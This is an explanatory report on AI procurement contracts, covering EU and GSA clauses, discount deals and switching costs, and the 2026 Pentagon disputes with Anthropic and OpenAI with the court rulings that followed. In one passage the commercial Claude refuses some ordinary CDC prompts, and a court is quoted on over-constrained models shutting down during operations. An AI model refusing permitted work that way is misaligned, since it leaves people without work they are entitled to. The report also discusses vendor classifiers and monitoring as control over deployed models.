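Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes optional clauses, some for buying AI systems and others for sellers that use AI in their work. The Deloitte refund shows why clauses on sellers' use of AI are useful. Deloitte's original report did not mention that its staff had used a generative AI tool, and a duty to disclose it would have given the department a reason to check the citations before paying. Neither Australia nor the EU seems to have published a count of contracts that use its clauses, so their effect on vendors is unknown.

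Buyers are more certain to get protective terms when the law requires them, as it does with audit rights for EU banks. A less familiar rule, Article 13 of the EU's Data Act, protects companies of any size by making an unfair term about data non-binding if one company imposes it on another. Examples include terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or prevent a customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. The rule covers data and the remedies for breaking duties about data, so it would not help a clinic whose AI tool is inaccurate.

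A term counts as imposed only if the weaker side tried to negotiate it and could not influence the wording. The company that supplied the term has to prove that it did not impose it. A European clinic that clicks "I agree" without asking for changes may have no protection. It is in a much better position if it first emails the vendor to ask for a change and keeps the refusal. The email takes little effort, so it is worth sending even when a small buyer expects a refusal.

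### Discounts before terms

In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within days, and Google charged 47 cents. These were OneGov deals, in which GSA negotiates directly with a manufacturer on behalf of every agency. The programme continues, and *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports a deal with discounts until 30 September 2028.

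GSA obtained the low prices before it had standard AI terms. MeriTalk quotes GSA official Koses as saying that the early deals were meant to bring in offers quickly and that standard AI terms to support them would come next. Vendors were therefore competing hardest for government customers more than a year before the clause took effect. GSA had some chance to ask for notice and export rights then, when a vendor that refused would have lost its place in the market. It still has part of that leverage because several vendors compete.

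Suppose an agency has 5,000 staff and the normal price of an assistant is $30 per person a month, or $1.8 million a year. The agency pays almost nothing in the first year. During that year its staff write prompts, connect files and get used to the product, which makes it costly to switch to a rival. The vendor can then charge more than an equally good rival over the next two years, as long as the total extra is no more than the cost of switching.

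| Cost of moving after the free year | Highest monthly price per person | Agency's net gain from the offer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | $35 | $1.2 million |
| $1.8 million | $45 | Nothing |
| $3 million | $55 | Loss of $1.2 million |

Instead of raising the price at renewal, the vendor could use the same advantage to refuse a notice clause. An agency can limit the price increase by fixing the renewal price when it accepts the offer.

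In their 2007 survey of research on switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe this pattern of bargains followed by high prices. They note that a customer's total bill can still be reasonable, because vendors competing for new customers may give away up front most of what they expect to gain later. This is less reassuring for a government, because the officials who benefit from the free year may not be the ones who negotiate the renewal.

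After a large hack of federal systems, Microsoft promised in 2021 to help agencies with security and gave many of them its more expensive security products free for a limited time. Former employees told ProPublica in 2024 that Microsoft expected agencies to pay for the products after the free period, because replacing them would be costly and awkward. Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent government request. Both accounts can be true, and either way the agencies had to choose between paying for the products and replacing them.

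### Whether strict terms drive vendors away

A buyer that asks for too much may get no offers. Baker Botts argued that the March terms might lead some AI companies to leave GSA's contracts, because federal sales are a small part of their revenue, and that agencies would then have to buy from weaker suppliers. In March the Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents federal contractors, warned that the draft could limit the government's access to commercial AI. Some companies suggested in August that they might sell to agencies without going through GSA.

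All of these warnings came from companies that were negotiating, or from their lawyers and trade associations, and threatening to leave is a normal bargaining move. The first weeks after 19 October do not settle whether vendors will leave. (US)AI's OneGov deal came out four days after the clause took effect, but (US)AI is a small company with much to gain from federal customers. A better test would be whether the largest developers accept the clause when their current federal agreements come up for renewal.

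There is some evidence that small companies drop out of government work. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that the number of small businesses receiving Defense Department contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, even though the department spent more on small businesses overall. Paperwork is one possible cause, but the government also combined its purchases into fewer, larger contracts over those years.

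If strict terms shut out smaller vendors, they can weaken the buyer who wrote them. Large developers have compliance departments and can spread the cost over many contracts, while a 200-person company can't. In its August comments, PSC welcomed the narrower licence but still asked GSA for a phased start and a lighter burden on small businesses (PSC, 2026). If only three vendors could meet the terms, the buyer's threat to go elsewhere would be less credible, and price and quality would suffer in ways the contract doesn't cover.

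Some protective terms raise the price more than others. On a $2 million order, GSA's 25% cap limits removal costs to $500,000. If one order in fifty ends for cause and removal costs the full $500,000, the vendor needs to add about $10,000, or 0.5% of the price, to cover the risk. Without a cap, a cautious small vendor might add far more, or not bid at all. Advance notice and standard exports should also add little, because the vendor prepares them once for all its customers. An open-ended duty to guarantee a neutral model was the hardest to price, since nobody could tell in advance what would breach it.

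A clinic is less likely to drive vendors away by asking for protective terms, because it can withdraw any request a vendor refuses. Its best chance of getting them is probably with a smaller integrator for which $60,000 a year is a significant sale. That vendor may agree in one meeting to monthly payment, test scores after each update and a free export, while a large developer's sales team might not reply. The integrator is also more likely to run out of money, so the clinic should ask for the export first and keep a copy of it.

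## The Pentagon's disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI over contract terms

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted one phrase in its contracts with AI developers. When Anthropic refused, the department did not drop the request and sign anyway, as a clinic could, and the government turned to powers that other buyers do not have. If better wording alone could give a buyer control over an AI system, the department should have been able to get that control.

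### The ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, one of its four deals with AI developers that year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic had written a looser usage policy for the military than for its business customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means the use of weapons that attack without a person making the decision.

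In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Such a term lets the buyer do anything the law permits, whatever the vendor's own policy says. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials in a strategy memo to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days.

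Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the bans. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needed it.

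Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation an hour later. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

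The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, so the government's leverage came mostly from outside the contract. An ordinary buyer can stop buying from a vendor, but it cannot order the vendor's other customers to stop.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The published part of the agreement lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". It addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons mainly by citing existing laws and the department's own policies.

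Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the deal was rushed. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March Altman announced amendments on social media. The new wording bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

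OpenAI has published only excerpts and did not say what kind of contract it had signed, so outsiders cannot tell how effective the amendments are.

### Who decides what the words mean

Anthropic wanted bans that would apply even to uses the government considered lawful. OpenAI's limits depend mostly on rules that the government interprets and, in the case of department policy, also writes. Tillipman points out that the government is often the only party interpreting the rules when the AI is used.

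The word "intentionally" gives the government more latitude under OpenAI's contract. If an analyst asked the system to map a foreign network's contacts and the output included profiles of 300 Americans, the department could say it never intended to watch them. OpenAI would struggle to prove a breach unless the unpublished text defines domestic surveillance to include such incidental results. Anthropic's wording also left a gap, since someone would still have to decide how many people must be watched for surveillance to be "mass".

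OpenAI says the contract ties the department to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, found only limited support for this in the published excerpt, which cites one edition of a weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023. If the department relaxed that directive in 2028, the words "as in effect on 25 January 2023" would hold it to the old version, but an undated reference might not.

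Restating the law in a contract still has some value, because OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's constitutional rights but could claim that the department had broken its agreement.

### Remedies that arrive late

A federal contractor normally has to keep working during a dispute, so its remedy is usually money, which may come months or years later. The 2025 agreements were "other transactions", which fall outside the usual disputes procedure unless the parties write one into the agreement. A right to end the contract does not undo a forbidden use that has already happened.

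Anthropic would also have had difficulty detecting a breach of its usage policy for the military, which the order describes as "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down once the model was running on military systems. A hospital that rents a hosted dictation tool is in a similar position, because its contract also covers a system that the other party operates.

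Asking questions was therefore one of Anthropic's few ways to check how Claude was used, but it turned out to be risky. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the company had raised the matter with Palantir and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use.

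### When neither side can leave

The military used Claude partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs on classified networks. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude was proposing targets in Maven during the campaign in Iran. It also reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would invoke "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Tillipman concludes that a vendor may not be able to end such a contract in practice.

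The department's own timetable supports the report, because it gave units 180 days to remove a product it had just called an urgent risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude during those months while banning contractors from using the company.

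Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor, which is more exit assistance than most buyers' contracts provide. The department still needed months to switch because it had no approved replacement doing the same work. Hegseth could use the department's agreements with three other developers in the negotiation, but the commanders who relied on Claude could not switch to those developers immediately.

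### The wording and the running system

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Two bans that hold even for lawful uses | "All lawful purposes", with references to existing rules |
| Where the model runs | On systems run by the department, its contractors and cloud companies | Only in OpenAI's cloud |
| What the vendor can see | Not the department's prompts | Use, through automated monitoring and cleared staff |
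| What the vendor can stop | Nothing, once a model is in place | Requests that its safety systems block |

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic refused and kept more practical control. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety systems, including classifiers (programs that check each use against its rules). It can update them without asking the department. It also does not supply models for devices in the field, where the military could build them into autonomous weapons.

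Nobody outside the deal knows what happens if an OpenAI classifier blocks a lawful request. The contract allows all lawful uses, but it also mentions "safety and oversight protocols". In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models without vendor policies that may limit lawful military applications, so he would probably want the block removed. Altman has said he hopes the government will tolerate the safety systems because OpenAI's models are the best. He expects at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wants, and that would weaken OpenAI's bargaining position.

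The government's arguments in court also undercut the importance of the "all lawful uses" term it demanded. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model "regardless of" the department's contractual rights. If so, signing the term on 27 February would not have removed the risk. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A buyer worried about hidden changes needs to test each new version and decide when to install it, and the department already did both.

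### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures in dispute | The President's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and a designation under section 3252 | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
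| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The department acted on a refused contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, so it does not cover a vendor that openly insists on a contract term. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to military contractors. Her ruling does not require the department to buy Claude, because she accepted that it may choose its vendors and lawfully end contracts.

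The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the military could not use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

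The different definitions explain most of the split, but the courts also weighed the technical evidence differently. Judge Lin relied on the department's power to test every version before installing it. The majority thought the secretary could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude. Tests cannot rule out rare or hidden behaviour, so the majority had a point about future versions. But this limit applies to every developer's models, so it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

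Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying she thought the law covered deliberate subversion but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, raises a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors.

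On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. He notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until a court rules otherwise.

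### Who should set the limits

The military argues that it needs uninterrupted supply because a commander cannot stop an operation to ask a company whether a use is allowed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders proposed nearly that in December 2025, when they suggested that the department call for permission to make an exception to a ban. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The public can also vote out a president but not a company's board. These are good reasons for the military to buy from another vendor, but they do not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude in office software that has no military use.

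Anthropic argues that a seller may say what its product is fit for. Amodei wrote that the limits came from how the models behave, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Tillipman points out that contractors restrict how the government uses their products all the time. The department had worked under these two bans for about two years without naming Anthropic as a supply chain risk. But Anthropic also said that dropping the bans would go against its values, so its objection is moral as well as technical. If a vendor the military depends on can insist on moral limits too, it has a lot of power.

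Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance and lethal force. She calls the current approach, in which agreements with single vendors settle them, "regulation by contract". Such agreements bind only those who sign them. If Anthropic had got the clause it wanted, the department could not have used Claude for mass surveillance, but it could have used another company's model instead. The public would also have had no say in the terms, apart from the kind of pressure that led Altman to amend OpenAI's.

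A statute would share some of these weaknesses, because officials would still interpret it first and much of the evidence would be classified. But the department could not escape it by switching models or vendors. Congress may take years to pass one, so vendors' restrictions may be the only extra limits until then. On this evidence, a restriction that depends only on wording is a poor substitute for a statute, and one that the vendor can enforce in its own cloud is somewhat better.

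### What ordinary buyers can use

Much of the dispute has no equivalent for a clinic or a bank. A private buyer cannot designate a vendor as a security risk or force it to sell, and other developers are unlikely to offer a clinic new terms within hours. A clinic also rarely wants to use a tool in a way the vendor forbids. Its usual problem is that the tool gets worse.

A clinic that uses a hosted tool is more exposed to the shutdown the generals feared than the department was, because the department had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not reach. The clinic also has no government powers to keep the service going.

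The drafting problems do apply to other buyers. A buyer that cites a law or vendor policy should specify the dated version. It should also replace words like "intentionally" with something it can check, such as whether the vendor's logs show a hospital's recordings in a training set.

Vendor restrictions can also affect ordinary work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A hospital laboratory that studies dangerous infections could get the same refusals, so it should test the tool on its real questions before signing and list its permitted uses in the order form.

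Buyers further down the supply chain can also lose a model because of a dispute that does not involve them. After the February orders, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. If a hospital's dictation vendor also sells to the government, the hospital's tool could change for the same reason. The hospital's notice clause should therefore cover every change of model, including one that the vendor makes to keep another customer.
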